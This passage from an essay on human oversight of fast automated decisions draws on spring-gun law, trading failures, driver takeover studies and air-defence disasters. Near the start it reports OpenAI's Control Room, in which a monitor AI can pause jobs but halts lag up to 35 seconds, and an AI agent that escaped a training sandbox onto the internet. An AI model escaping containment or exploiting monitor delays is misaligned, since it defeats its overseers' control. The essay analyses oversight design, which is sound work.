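A stop button makes a compulsory wait unnecessary only if people can halt the machine quickly enough when something goes wrong. *Control Room*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a research job.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that the delay comes from how the system checks permissions. Another AI model monitors the job and can raise an alarm or pause it directly. Control Room then marks the job as stopped, and the software that runs the model refuses the job's next request. But that software temporarily stores recent permissions, so the job may continue for up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

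The hospital's program needs 50 milliseconds to disable a server. In 35 seconds, a program working at that speed could disable 700 of them. A halt order could therefore end a long series of wrong actions, but it would come far too late to prevent the first one. To prevent that, the designers have to put the delay before the program acts.

Noticing the problem can also take much longer than stopping it. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that reached the internet from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. Two and a half hours is more than 250 times Control Room's 35 seconds, so a faster stop button alone would have made little difference.

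Control Room also suits the fourth view because, if it breaks down or someone tampers with it, it refuses every request until it is working again. This default is sensible for a research job, which can usually wait a few days, but in a ship's missile defence it would leave the crew unprotected whenever the system failed.

### When waiting wrongs the victim

The duty to retreat doesn't support a law that makes a ship's guns wait. The duty applies only when a man knows that retreat is completely safe, and it has never required anyone to stand still and be hit. A man who retreats also takes the risk with his own life, while a legislature that makes the guns wait risks the lives of the crew.

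Leys respects this limit. He would require drones to absorb the first attack unless it threatens human life, in which case they may fire before it lands. A government that loses eight drones can ask the attacker to pay for them, but it can't replace eight sailors.

The choice is harder when waiting protects some people and endangers others. Suppose a weapon recommends 1,000 strikes, 20 of them by mistake, and each mistaken strike would kill one innocent person. If a five-second wait lets the operators catch half of the mistakes, it saves ten lives. In the other 980 cases, the target is a real attacker. The wait will lead to more innocent deaths than it prevents if more than 1 in 98 of those attackers kills an innocent person during the extra five seconds. Almost no distant attackers would, but many in boats already alongside might.

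Steinhoff's argument that a victim need not run extra risks to spare his attacker doesn't settle these cases, because the ten people saved are not attackers and have the same claim to protection as the crew. A legislature could therefore reasonably require a wait that leads to a few deaths on its own side if waiting saves clearly more innocent people elsewhere.

This view could not justify a wait that nobody uses. If a hospital has no engineer on duty at three in the morning, a five-second pause for review only lets the malware run for five more seconds.

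### Slowing down alone

A trading pause works because it stops all buyers and sellers at once, so none of them gains from another's delay. Even small differences between exchanges' procedures matter. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* reports that inconsistencies in when and how exchanges responded to market problems one day in 2015 made those problems worse, and the exchanges later agreed to align their procedures.

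The main weakness of the fourth view is that a law passed in Washington can't pause a Russian drone or a piece of malware, particularly when rivals have created the time pressure by racing each other. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* takes a similar position on AI development. It calls for collective action among the leading laboratories, together with government measures that change their incentives. A company that slowed down by itself would risk losing its place to a competitor.

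One side can still sometimes slow down alone. IEX did, and it has kept a modest share of American trading because investors who were losing money to faster traders could send their orders there. Victims of an attack can't choose a slower attacker, but they can sometimes withstand losing the first exchange. Leys's swarm has spare drones, and a company with good backups can let malware ruin a file server and restore it the next morning.

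Viteznik's proposal passes this test better than it first appears to. By excluding incoming munitions, she removes most of the engagements in which an enemy could exploit a five-second wait. In many of the others, such as an attack on a command post that has been in the same building for a week, the enemy would gain nothing from the wait. The danger remains in engagements that fall between these two kinds, and a fast-moving enemy would try to create more of them.

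### What waiting means for the hospital

If the program had to wait 5 seconds before taking any action, it would act too late to save the records. But if it first cuts the hospital's own network, the records are out of reach, and an engineer has an hour before the network comes back to do the 5-second review of the alarm.

At the minimum of 5 seconds each, 400 reviews would take only 33 minutes of the engineers' time in a year. The 400 hours of lost non-urgent care are the larger loss, so the hospital would do better to shorten the hold than to hurry the engineer. If its staff could learn to restore the network safely in five minutes, the loss of care would fall to about 33 hours.

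Once the network is off, saving the records is no longer a reason to disable the outside server. To justify disabling it, the hospital would have to show that the server was still attacking, that the hospital couldn't safely reconnect, and that neither the server's owner nor the police would act in time. All three might occasionally be true, and the engineer would then be deciding with far better evidence than the program had.

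The plan fails if urgent care depends on the network. A patient whose heart monitor goes silent may die long before the hour is up. The hospital could run its monitors on a separate network that the program can't disconnect, but it would have to build one before the malware arrived.

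## Can a rule written in advance fit the case it meets?

Every workable plan for the hospital includes a rule that somebody wrote before the alarm. People who trust pre-authorisation think careful authors can make that rule fit the cases that arise, while those who want a human present expect some case that the authors never thought of and only someone on the spot would notice.

A spring gun is a loaded gun fixed in place that fires when someone treads on a wire or opens a door, which is about the simplest rule anyone could write in advance. English and American judges have argued for two hundred years about whether such a rule can fit the case it meets.

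### What the owner could have done in person

The early English law favoured landowners. In Ilott v Wilkes (1820), a man gathering nuts in a wood trod on the wire of a spring gun. He knew there were guns in the wood, and the judges ruled against him. One judge reasoned that because the man knew about the guns, he had in effect shot himself.

*Bird v Holbrook* (1828) reached the opposite result. Holbrook grew expensive tulips in a walled garden nearly a mile from his house. After thieves took about £20 worth of flowers and roots, he set a spring gun there and kept it secret. Bird went in to fetch a stray peafowl, and the gun wounded him. He sued and won. Chief Justice Best, who had also sat in the earlier case, relied mainly on the lack of warning, since a secret gun can only injure people, not deter them. Mr Justice Burrough gave a broader reason: "no man can do indirectly that which he is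 forbidden to do directly." Holbrook could not lawfully have shot Bird, or even arrested him, if he had been there.

An Iowa couple, Edward and Bertha Briney, lost on the same principle in Katko v. Briney (1971), which is reprinted in CALI's *Defenses Against the Intentional Torts*, an American casebook. For ten years people had been breaking into an empty farmhouse that Bertha had inherited. The Brineys boarded it up, posted signs, and finally tied a shotgun to a bed so that it would fire when someone opened the bedroom door. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to leg height at Bertha's suggestion. Five weeks later Marvin Katko, who worked at a petrol station, broke in to steal old bottles and fruit jars, and the gun blew away part of his shin. A jury awarded him $30,000. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld the award because an owner may not maim a thief just to protect property,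 and so may not set up a machine to do it. The Brineys had to sell 80 of their 120 acres to pay.

Under this rule, an owner may use a device only to do what he could lawfully do in person. The rule therefore permits some spring guns. The judge in Katko's trial told the jury that one would be justified against an intruder who was committing a violent felony or endangering someone's life. In *State v. Moore* (1863), Connecticut's highest court held that setting a gun on one's own premises was not unlawful in itself.

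An owner who sets a spring gun takes a risk that he would not take if he fired in person. A householder who shoots a burglar, reasonably but wrongly believing that the burglar is about to kill him, usually has a defence. If a spring gun shoots the same burglar, the owner has none, because the standard American statement of the rule requires that the intruder really was dangerous. In *Grant v. Hass* (1903), the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas considered a gun that guarded a melon patch, at a time when Texas let people kill to prevent theft at night. Bohlen and Burns (1926), in *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices*, take the case to mean that the owner bears the risk that whoever trips the wire is not a thief.

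If courts extended this rule to software, the hospital would be worse off with a program than with a night engineer. An engineer who reasonably mistook an innocent owner's server for an attacker's could raise the mistake as a defense, but a chief executive who had left the choice to the program could not.

### Why some laws ban the device altogether

*People v. Ceballos*, decided by the Supreme Court of California in 1974, also involved a burglary. Don Ceballos lived alone above his garage. After someone stole his tools and someone later tried to force the garage lock, he rigged a pistol to fire at anyone who opened the doors. Two days later it shot an unarmed sixteen-year-old named Stephen in the face. A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon, and the court unanimously upheld the conviction.

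Ceballos argued that he could lawfully have shot a burglar himself. The court disagreed, because nobody was at home and the burglary threatened nobody's life. It added that an owner who is present may realise what is going on and not shoot. The court also refused to use the if-present rule in criminal cases at all, because it makes guilt depend on luck. A man who sets a trap gun can't know whether he has committed a crime until he learns who triggered it. Such devices are "without mercy or discretion", so in the meantime the gun endangers children, firemen and the police.

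The *Model Penal Code* contains a similar ban in section 3.06(5). Using a device to protect property is justified only if the device is not designed to cause death or serious injury and the user knows of no substantial risk that it will. Its use must also be reasonable, and either the device must be customary for that purpose or the user must make reasonable efforts to warn likely intruders. A deadly device fails this test even if its owner could lawfully have shot the intruder himself. The subsection covers only the protection of property, so it has little bearing on a ship's guns, which protect a crew.

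Iowa eventually went further than its court had in 1971. Under the Iowa Code's section on *Spring guns and traps* (2026), it is a crime to set a trap for people that can seriously injure them, even if it never goes off. England banned spring guns in 1827, after a public outcry over the nut-gatherer's case. The ban is still in force, as the Court of Appeal's *R v Cockburn* (2008) shows. Nigel Cockburn had rigged a steel plate, with about twenty long nails welded to it, to swing down when anyone opened his shed. It hit an army officer who was lawfully investigating the property and had put an arm across his face for protection.

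The English ban has never covered devices used inside a dwelling house to protect it between sunset and sunrise. Parliament presumably thought that almost anyone who trips a wire in someone else's house at night is a burglar. Limiting the place and the hours makes even a crude rule fit better, and people who write modern pre-authorisations, such as advance control directives, use the same technique.

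The flat ban suits the second view better than the if-present rule does, because under the ban the owner knows on Monday, when he makes the decision, whether he may set the gun. But the ban never allows him to use a deadly device to guard property, which is a problem for supporters of that view.

### What better sensors would change

Bohlen and Burns explain that the spring guns of their day couldn't tell a lawful visitor from a thief, choose how much force to use, or warn anyone just before firing. A security robot can do all three, at least roughly. *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots* (Meyerowitz, 2019) describes a manufacturer's video in which two robots roll up to a man peering through windows. He runs off, and a drone follows him.

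Much of the old objection therefore looks out of date. A camera could have shown that Stephen was an unarmed boy and that Ceballos's house was empty, and a loudspeaker could have been used to ask Bird what he was doing in the garden. Current AI systems could also hold that conversation and assess whether his story about the peafowl was true.

Sensors wouldn't have helped the Brineys, though, because their rule itself was bad. Their gun shot a thief, as they had intended. They lost because protecting fruit jars doesn't justify shooting a man in the leg, and a perfect camera confirming that he was a thief wouldn't have changed that.

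The complaint about discretion also still has some force. In *Johnson v. Patterson* (1840), a case about a man who had put down poison for his neighbour's fowls, the Supreme Court of Connecticut objected that spring guns kill "without the interposition of any intelligent being", so that a poacher and a lost, insane wanderer suffer alike. A program with a list of exceptions spares the wanderer only if someone thought to include him. If the program can recognise him without a list, it is exercising its own judgement, which may well produce better results but leaves the person who signed the order knowing less about what she has permitted. Supporters of pre-authorisation want a system flexible enough to handle surprises and predictable enough for the signer to know what she is approving, but making it more flexible tends to make it less predictable.

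How much this matters depends on how serious the harm is. Bohlen and Burns doubt that the law has ever followed Burrough's maxim, because the law lets landowners put up barbed wire and spiked railings, which can hurt a harmless trespasser slightly more than the owner could lawfully hurt him in person. The law tolerates this because the injuries are minor, people can see the fence or expect one, and the owner has no other practical way to guard a long boundary. They found only two appeal cases in which fences or other moderately dangerous devices had injured an intruder.

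Disconnecting the hospital's own network harms strangers even less than a fence does, so a rough rule is enough. A rough rule is not enough for disabling an outside server, because that can do much more damage than a scratch from a fence, the server's owner gets no warning, and the hospital usually has another way to save the records.

### Quinn's retaliation devices

In *The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish* (1985), the American philosopher Warren Quinn tried to explain why anyone may punish a criminal when the punishment comes too late to prevent the crime. He imagined devices that detect a serious wrong and afterwards inflict a set harm on the wrongdoer. Once someone has switched a device on, nobody can stop it.

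Quinn starts from ordinary self-protection. People may put a dangerous obstacle, such as a spiked fence, in an attacker's way. If no fence is possible, he argues, they may instead set up a device that will inflict similar harm on the attacker after the attack, so long as he knows about it beforehand. Like the fence, the device is meant to deter him, and its owner hopes it will never operate. If it does, nobody makes a new decision to hurt anyone. The right to set up the threat therefore covers the harm that follows, and no separate right to inflict it is needed. Quinn then replaces the device with police and judges and says that the moral position is unchanged.

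This resembles the reasoning on which the nut-gatherer lost, since he also knew what he was risking. The Connecticut judges answered that if knowing the risk were enough, a state could justly impose death for every offence, because any offender can avoid the penalty by obeying the law. That objection doesn't apply to Quinn's account, which limits how severe the threatened harm may be and so, like Iowa's, doesn't let anyone threaten to take off a man's leg to protect some jars.

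Another objection is that a good reason for making a threat can disappear once the threat has failed. Gregory Kavka argued in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) that a government might be right to intend nuclear retaliation, because the intention prevents war, but wrong to retaliate if war came anyway. By then the retaliation would kill a great many people and protect nobody. Quinn's devices avoid this problem only because nobody can switch them off, and whoever chose to build them that way should have to defend the choice. Quinn's supporters can reply, correctly, that a threat works badly if everyone expects its maker to relent, but this argument is stronger when the threatened harm is modest.

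Misidentification is the decisive problem for the hospital. Quinn's argument works because the wrongdoer knew about the device and could have chosen to stay away. The clinic whose server is disabled by mistake had no such choice, so even if Quinn is right about attackers, his argument gives the hospital no right to harm the two innocent owners.

The hospital's program also differs from his devices in that it acts to stop an attack that is still going on, so justifying what it does to real attackers doesn't require a theory of retaliation.

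### One mistake or two a year

Each time an alarm goes off, there is a 1 in 200 chance that the server belongs to an innocent party. A person with two seconds to decide, who acted on a belief that was 99.5 per cent likely to be true, would have acted reasonably by any ordinary standard. If the server turned out to belong to a clinic, most people would call that an honest mistake.

The chief executive sees it differently, because her decision covers 400 alarms. She should expect two innocent victims a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in the first year is about 87 per cent. Over five years she should expect ten, and the chance of none is less than 1 in 20,000. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person causes a result knowingly if she is practically certain that her conduct will cause it. The chief executive is plainly that certain of an innocent victim over five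 years of alarms, though not from any single alarm.

Does that make her like someone who knowingly damages a clinic's server? Kenneth Simons argues in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012) that knowing a large activity will harm some unidentified person is usually less culpable than knowing a particular act will harm a particular person. Otherwise, anyone who built a long tunnel could be a killer, since a big enough project can be expected to kill a worker.

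An ambulance service is a closer comparison. Its managers know that if their drivers keep going through red lights, one will eventually hit somebody. Hardly anyone thinks this makes the managers criminals. Patients would often die if the ambulances waited, and the drivers slow down at junctions. The people the practice puts at risk may need an ambulance themselves one day.

The hospital compares badly with the ambulance because it has the safer option of disconnecting its own network. The outside owners also get nothing from the program that endangers them, unless they happen to be patients. So although the harm to two victims a year is a side effect, the hospital isn't entitled to accept it while the safer option works. If disconnecting would endanger patients, the hospital would compare much better with the ambulance, and a court might well tolerate the same two errors.

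Attackers often take over other people's machines, so the clinic's server may really be sending the malware even though the clinic is innocent. If so, the hospital saves its records by disabling the server, and the clinic's loss is hard to call a side effect. The hospital would be deliberately sacrificing someone else's property to save its own, and it would have to show that this was the lesser harm.

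The same arithmetic applies to human decisions. A police chief who arms 10,000 officers knows that some of them will eventually shoot someone harmless. But each officer looks at the person before firing, and a court can blame or clear that officer individually. No one makes that judgment when the program acts, so more of the responsibility falls on whoever approved the policy. The expected harm is much greater when the targets are people, as with the Israeli targeting system in Gaza that reportedly misidentified about 10 per cent of its targets.

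Repeated errors do give the hospital a chance to learn. Mistaking the first clinic for an attacker may be an unlucky error. If the chief executive reads the log, sees that the program confuses clinics with attackers and leaves it running unchanged, the same mistake about a second clinic is much harder to excuse. The judges in Quoine took the same view of a programmer who keeps a rule running after learning that it misfires.

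### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A rule can also stop fitting because the people who use it have changed something around it. Spring guns are a simple example. In *Pierce v. Commonwealth*, a 1923 Virginia case, a spring gun killed a man at a door that turned out to be unlocked, and the man who had set the gun pleaded that he was guilty only of forgetfulness.

Knight Capital, one of the largest share traders in America, made a costly mistake by leaving old code in its order-routing system. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, the system still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent out small orders until they added up to what a customer had asked for, using a counter to determine when to stop. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

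In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers that ran the system and missed the eighth. The new software reused a signal that had once switched on Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying that signal reached the eighth server and activated the old function. Without its counter, the function could not detect that an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders.

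Over the next 45 minutes the system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $170,000 a second. It survived the week only because outside investors put in new money. A rival took it over the following year.

This case supports both sides. A clerk filling those 212 orders by hand would have noticed fairly soon that the customers already had their shares. But Knight had plenty of people present, and they didn't help. Starting at about 8 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, the system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error. Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't set them up as alarms. Once trading went wrong, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which spread the fault to them too.

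A better rule would have stopped the trading sooner than a better clerk could have. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The account ended up holding positions worth more than $6 billion. At the average rate those positions grew, a working limit would have stopped the trading within about a second. Whoever writes a pre-authorisation should therefore put the stopping condition in a separate program from the one that acts, so that a fault in the acting program can't disable both. They should also test the stopping condition again whenever anyone changes the software around it.

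### The evidence that would settle it

An average error rate can hide the problem that most worries supporters of human judgement. Suppose the designers foresaw the kinds of alarm that make up 380 of the hospital's 400, but not the other 20. If both of the year's errors fall among those 20, the program is wrong on 10 per cent of unforeseen alarms and never wrong on the rest. If attackers then invent something new and unforeseen alarms rise to 100 a year, the same program would hit about ten innocent owners a year instead of two.

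The most useful figures would therefore be the error rate in conditions the designers did not foresee and how often those conditions arise. The error rate is hard to measure because a tester needs about 600 trials in a row without an error to be 95 per cent confident that it is below 1 in 200. At 20 strange alarms a year, the hospital would need 30 years to complete that many trials. Simulations are quicker, but they contain only situations that somebody has imagined.

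A partial solution is to have one team write the rule and a second team, which has never seen it, write the test cases, drawing some from real incidents and inventing others. The testers would count missed attacks as well as wrongful hits, because a program that never acted would have no wrongful hits. If the error rate on the second team's cases were close to the rate on ordinary ones, the case for pre-authorisation would be strong. If it were far higher, as in the example above, the order should limit the pre-authorised action to familiar alarms and have the program disconnect the hospital's own network for all others.

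People would have to take the same test, with the same information and no more time than they would really have. A program that fails on one strange alarm in ten is still the better choice if an engineer with a few seconds to respond fails on two in ten.

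## Do a few more seconds let a person judge?

The hospital is invented, but researchers have timed real drivers, soldiers and students on similar tasks. Their results matter both to people who want a human to decide at the time and to people who want a law that makes machines wait, because both groups assume that a person can use a few seconds to judge.

When people have little time to judge, some fail because it runs out before they understand what is happening. Others have time to see that something is wrong but accept the machine's answer anyway. More time helps the first group but may do nothing for the second.

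### Drivers taking back the wheel

Much of the evidence comes from studies of cars that drive themselves until they meet something they can't handle, then sound an alarm and hand control back to the driver. Americans for Responsible Innovation bases its three-second minimum on such studies and says extra time keeps helping up to about seven seconds. It doesn't name a study, but the range closely matches the results of a Dutch experiment.

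In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 young drivers animated clips of motorway traffic that lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each of 24 clips, the drivers placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and marked each one as faster than their own car, slower or the same. Three seconds was enough to learn which lanes the cars were in. As the clips got longer, drivers counted the cars more accurately up to about 7 seconds and placed them more accurately up to about 12. Their estimates of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

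The experiment did not include a five-second clip. Someone given five seconds would probably know roughly where everything was but have a poor idea of how fast it was moving, and an officer watching a boat turn towards a warship needs to know both. The drivers who felt they had enough time also did not do noticeably better than those who felt rushed, so a court should be wary of an operator's assurance that five seconds was enough.

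People can react to a warning well before they understand the situation. In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) put BMW employees in a driving simulator and gave them a distracting task on a screen while the car drove itself. The car then approached a crash at 120 kilometres an hour and warned them either 5 or 7 seconds before impact. Among the 28 drivers in the final analysis, those who braked did so after an average of 2.1 seconds when they had 5 seconds' warning and 3.1 seconds when they had 7. The drivers with less time decided faster but generally worse, and three of them made unnecessary full stops or swerved on to the hard shoulder. Few in either group looked over a shoulder before changing lanes. Even the drivers with 7 seconds braked and swerved about three times as hard as a comparison group who had been driving all along.

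Drivers need even longer to notice hidden dangers. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues, 2016) compared drivers who had kept control throughout with drivers who took over 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a possible hazard. The drivers who had kept control detected nearly 40 per cent more hazards than those who took over 4 seconds before. Drivers who took over needed at least 8 seconds to do as well.

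Knowing the scene doesn't guarantee a good decision either. Another paper called *Take over!* (Lu, Happee and de Winter, 2020) reports an experiment in which 32 people watched clips of traffic, some of which ended just short of a stationary car. The participants then chose whether to steer left, steer right, brake or do nothing. How well they remembered the traffic only weakly to moderately predicted whether they chose correctly.

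Drivers also differ widely in how long they take to resume control. EE World, a trade publication, reports that drivers in research by Eriksson and Stanton took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent, though some were probably in no hurry. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, cite a study on real roads which found that drivers can need at least 15 seconds to go back to watching the road normally.

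These results support Viteznik's claim that less than three seconds is too little time, but they don't show that five seconds is enough for a decision to kill. She presents five seconds only as a minimum.

### Old information and late decisions

Viteznik's ten-second upper limit comes from research on combat identification, the task of telling friends from enemies. An experiment in Bryant (2013), *Impact of civilians on the effectiveness of blue force tracking*, is consistent with that limit. Twenty-four people played infantry soldiers in a simulation with enemies, friendly troops and civilians. A display of the friendly soldiers' live positions greatly improved their performance. When the display ran ten seconds late, they were significantly more likely to attack a friendly soldier, but no more likely to attack a civilian.

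But Bryant delayed the data rather than the decision, and someone who waits ten seconds in front of a live display has newer information at the end of the wait. The experiment therefore supports keeping positions up to date but gives little reason to hurry. Better information can even reduce the time a person needs. In an experiment with 36 participants, Ho, Tombu and colleagues, in *Blue force tracking for dismounted soldiers*, found that people with such displays engaged the enemy faster.

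### Agreeing with the machine

Automation bias can appear even when people have better information in front of them. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flight task with instruments that were always right. Some students also had a computer that gave them prompts and advice, which were usually right. When its advice contradicted the instruments, they followed it about two times in three. They responded to only 59 per cent of the events it failed to mention, while students without a computer responded to 97 per cent.

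*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) summarises two more recent experiments that varied the time people had. Rieger and Manzey gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. The shorter limit affected performance whether or not a computer advised them, which suggests that some of them ran out of time. Participants also accepted much of the computer's wrong advice. Tatasciore and Loft gave people 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject a program's choice of unmanned vehicle for a mission. People with 25 seconds caught more of the program's errors, which is the best evidence here that a compulsory wait can reduce deference.

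Salatino and colleagues then gave a moral task to 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. Acting as drone pilots, the participants had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, sometimes with an AI system's recommendation. They attacked in 96 per cent of cases where an attack was clearly justified and 2 per cent of cases where it was clearly wrong. In the hard cases, an attack would kill enemies but endanger civilians or infrastructure, while holding back could endanger allied troops. Participants attacked in 60 per cent of these cases. The paper reports no effect of either the time limit or the AI on these choices.

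The participants did feel less responsible with the AI. On a scale from -100 to 100, they rated their responsibility at 75 on average without it and 69 with it. The average was 73 when they had 15 seconds and 71 when they had 4. Salatino and colleagues think the difference between the two time limits supports the idea that time pressure may lead people to rely too much on machines, but two points on a 200-point scale is weak evidence for that. A person can feel slightly less responsible and still decide well, and the paper doesn't report how often anyone accepted wrong advice.

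In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) suggest two reasons why people defer to machines. The machine's recommendation is easy to see, while reasons to reject it take effort to find. An operator also takes the blame if she wrongly overrules the machine, but can blame the machine if she wrongly agrees with it. Five more seconds would give her some time to look for reasons to reject the recommendation, but wouldn't change who takes the blame.

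The hospital's engineer won't run out of time once the network is off. But only one alarm in 200 will point to an innocent owner's server. After six months of agreeing with the program, she may stop checking the alarms. The hospital could mix invented alarms that point to innocent owners' servers with the real ones and count how many she catches.

### One minute over Kuwait

Viteznik cites an American Patriot battery's shooting down of a British Tornado in 2003 as a decision made in under ten seconds. According to the official British summary, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about one minute. That is about twelve times the minimum she proposes, so the case is evidence against the idea that a few more seconds would have been enough.

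At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. Ground crew had checked its transponder, which identifies it as friendly, before the engines started. The transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and nothing in the cockpit indicated the fault. As the pilot began his descent, the aircraft's path matched the Patriot computer's description of an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar.

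The symbol for such a missile appeared on the battery's screen, apparently coming straight at the crew. They queried the transponder and got no reply. They fired, and their missile killed both airmen.

The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Waiting would have helped even if nobody had used the time to think, because new evidence would have arrived. A program instructed to keep checking could have used that evidence just as well.

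The crew had little else to check. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They also lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile was broad enough to cover those from around the world, but the inquiry thought it should have covered only the threat from Iraq.

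The crews' training and expectations made things worse. The Army had taught them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", prepared them for heavy missile attacks, and given them little practice with false alarms. McCarthy's thesis on the case reports Defense Science Board figures showing that, in the 30 days of operations, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. An unidentified track was far more likely to be friendly than their training had led crews to expect.

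*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense' (2004)* reports that American investigators concluded that the crew that shot down the jet had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules. The legal allowance for hasty decisions would cover the crew, but not the people who decided how the computer would describe what it detected and how the crew would be trained.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an account by an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, describes how commanders tried to add a pause after the Tornado and how it failed. Batteries kept their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing. Less than two weeks later, the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. The pause had given people time to think,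 but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order that ended it was in effect an order to fire. The first available launcher fired, and its missile destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

Hawley is pessimistic about asking people to supervise fast machines. He quotes a general who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He wants crews to train longer and on difficult cases, so they learn when to distrust the system. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever the rules require.

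*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis and observes that organisations can use the same technology very differently. However, an Aegis ship had already made a much worse mistake.

### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. At 10:17, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The flight was 27 minutes late. The ship's radar picked it up almost at once. A crewman looked for it in a list of civilian flights and missed it. Another crewman reported a signal that suggested an F-14 fighter, probably because his equipment was still pointed at the airport and had picked up a military aircraft there.

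The ship sent repeated warnings, mostly on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. At about 10:20 the captain, Will Rogers, began to treat the aircraft as a serious threat. Over the next 3 minutes and 40 seconds, men in the control room told him that it was descending and speeding up towards the ship, but the ship's recordings show that the aircraft was climbing. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial airliner, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. At 10:24 the ship fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on the airliner.

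Rogers had more than 40 times as long as a five-second rule would have given him. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, put much of the blame on stress and "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once crewmen had heard the aircraft was an F-14, they unconsciously misread the data to fit that belief. They had reason to expect an attack because intelligence reports had warned of one around the 4 July holiday, and because missiles from an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors the year before on the USS Stark, which had not fired back.

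The error was easier to make because the large screens in front of Rogers did not show altitude. Someone had to read it from a small display and call it out in a noisy room, and the display showed changing numbers without indicating whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The machine had the altitude right and people reported it wrongly, so this was not automation bias. A screen that showed the aircraft climbing would probably have helped Rogers more than another minute.

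The commander of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft during the same minutes and decided it was not a threat. It would not pass close to his ship, it was not using a targeting radar, and he doubted that an F-14 could do much harm to a ship. He used his time well, but his task was easier than Rogers's because his ship was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not heading for it.

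### Whether AI would buy time in a nuclear alert

Some military planners hope that AI could detect a nuclear launch sooner and so give leaders longer to think. Amoroso and colleagues doubt it, because officers may have to spend whatever time the AI saves on checking whether it is right.

They give three reasons why officers would have to check an alarm. A system that is accurate on average can still be wrong about a particular alarm, and one mistake could start a nuclear war. Researchers who try to fool AI systems have also found errors that a person would easily avoid. Finally, it is often hard to find out why a system raised an alarm, which makes the check slower.

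Suppose a missile will land 25 minutes after launch (all figures here are invented). An older warning system takes 5 minutes to detect the launch and officers take 4 to confirm it, which leaves 16 minutes for a decision. An AI system detects the launch in 1 minute, but officers need 9 to confirm it. That leaves 15 minutes, one less than with the older system, even though detection was faster.

Amoroso and colleagues describe a risk but don't measure it. Officers have to check warnings from older systems too, so only the extra checking counts against AI. They could also do some of that checking by comparing the alarm with an independent radar, without working out how the AI reached its answer. But Amoroso and colleagues do identify a real temptation, because skipping the check is the easiest way to keep the minutes that AI saves. Officers who skip it are trusting the machine when a mistake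 would do the most harm.

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, faced a similar decision in September 1983, when a satellite warning system showed five American missiles on their way. He had a few minutes and no proof, but he correctly reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably triggered the warning. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and that ground radar showed nothing. His expectation helped him because it happened to be correct, while the Vincennes crew's expectation misled them.

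### A test with real crews

Most of the drivers in these experiments were students or employees of a car company, and nobody could get hurt. Weapons crews have more training and more to fear, and they may wait months before anything happens, so they might do better or worse than the drivers. The Belgian cadets and officers were the most similar to weapons crews, but they saw only pictures of the results of their decisions. The two military disasters involved real crews, but investigators studied them because they went wrong, and nobody wrote long reports about crews that took a second look at an airliner and let it pass.

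A better experiment would put working air-defence crews in a realistic simulator and give them 2, 5, 10 or 60 seconds to decide. The machine would give correct advice in some trials, wrong advice in others, and none in the rest. If crews did badly in five seconds without advice, five seconds would be too short. If they did well alone but followed the machine when it was wrong, the problem would be deference to the machine. The researchers would also have to count the attacks that crews failed to stop.

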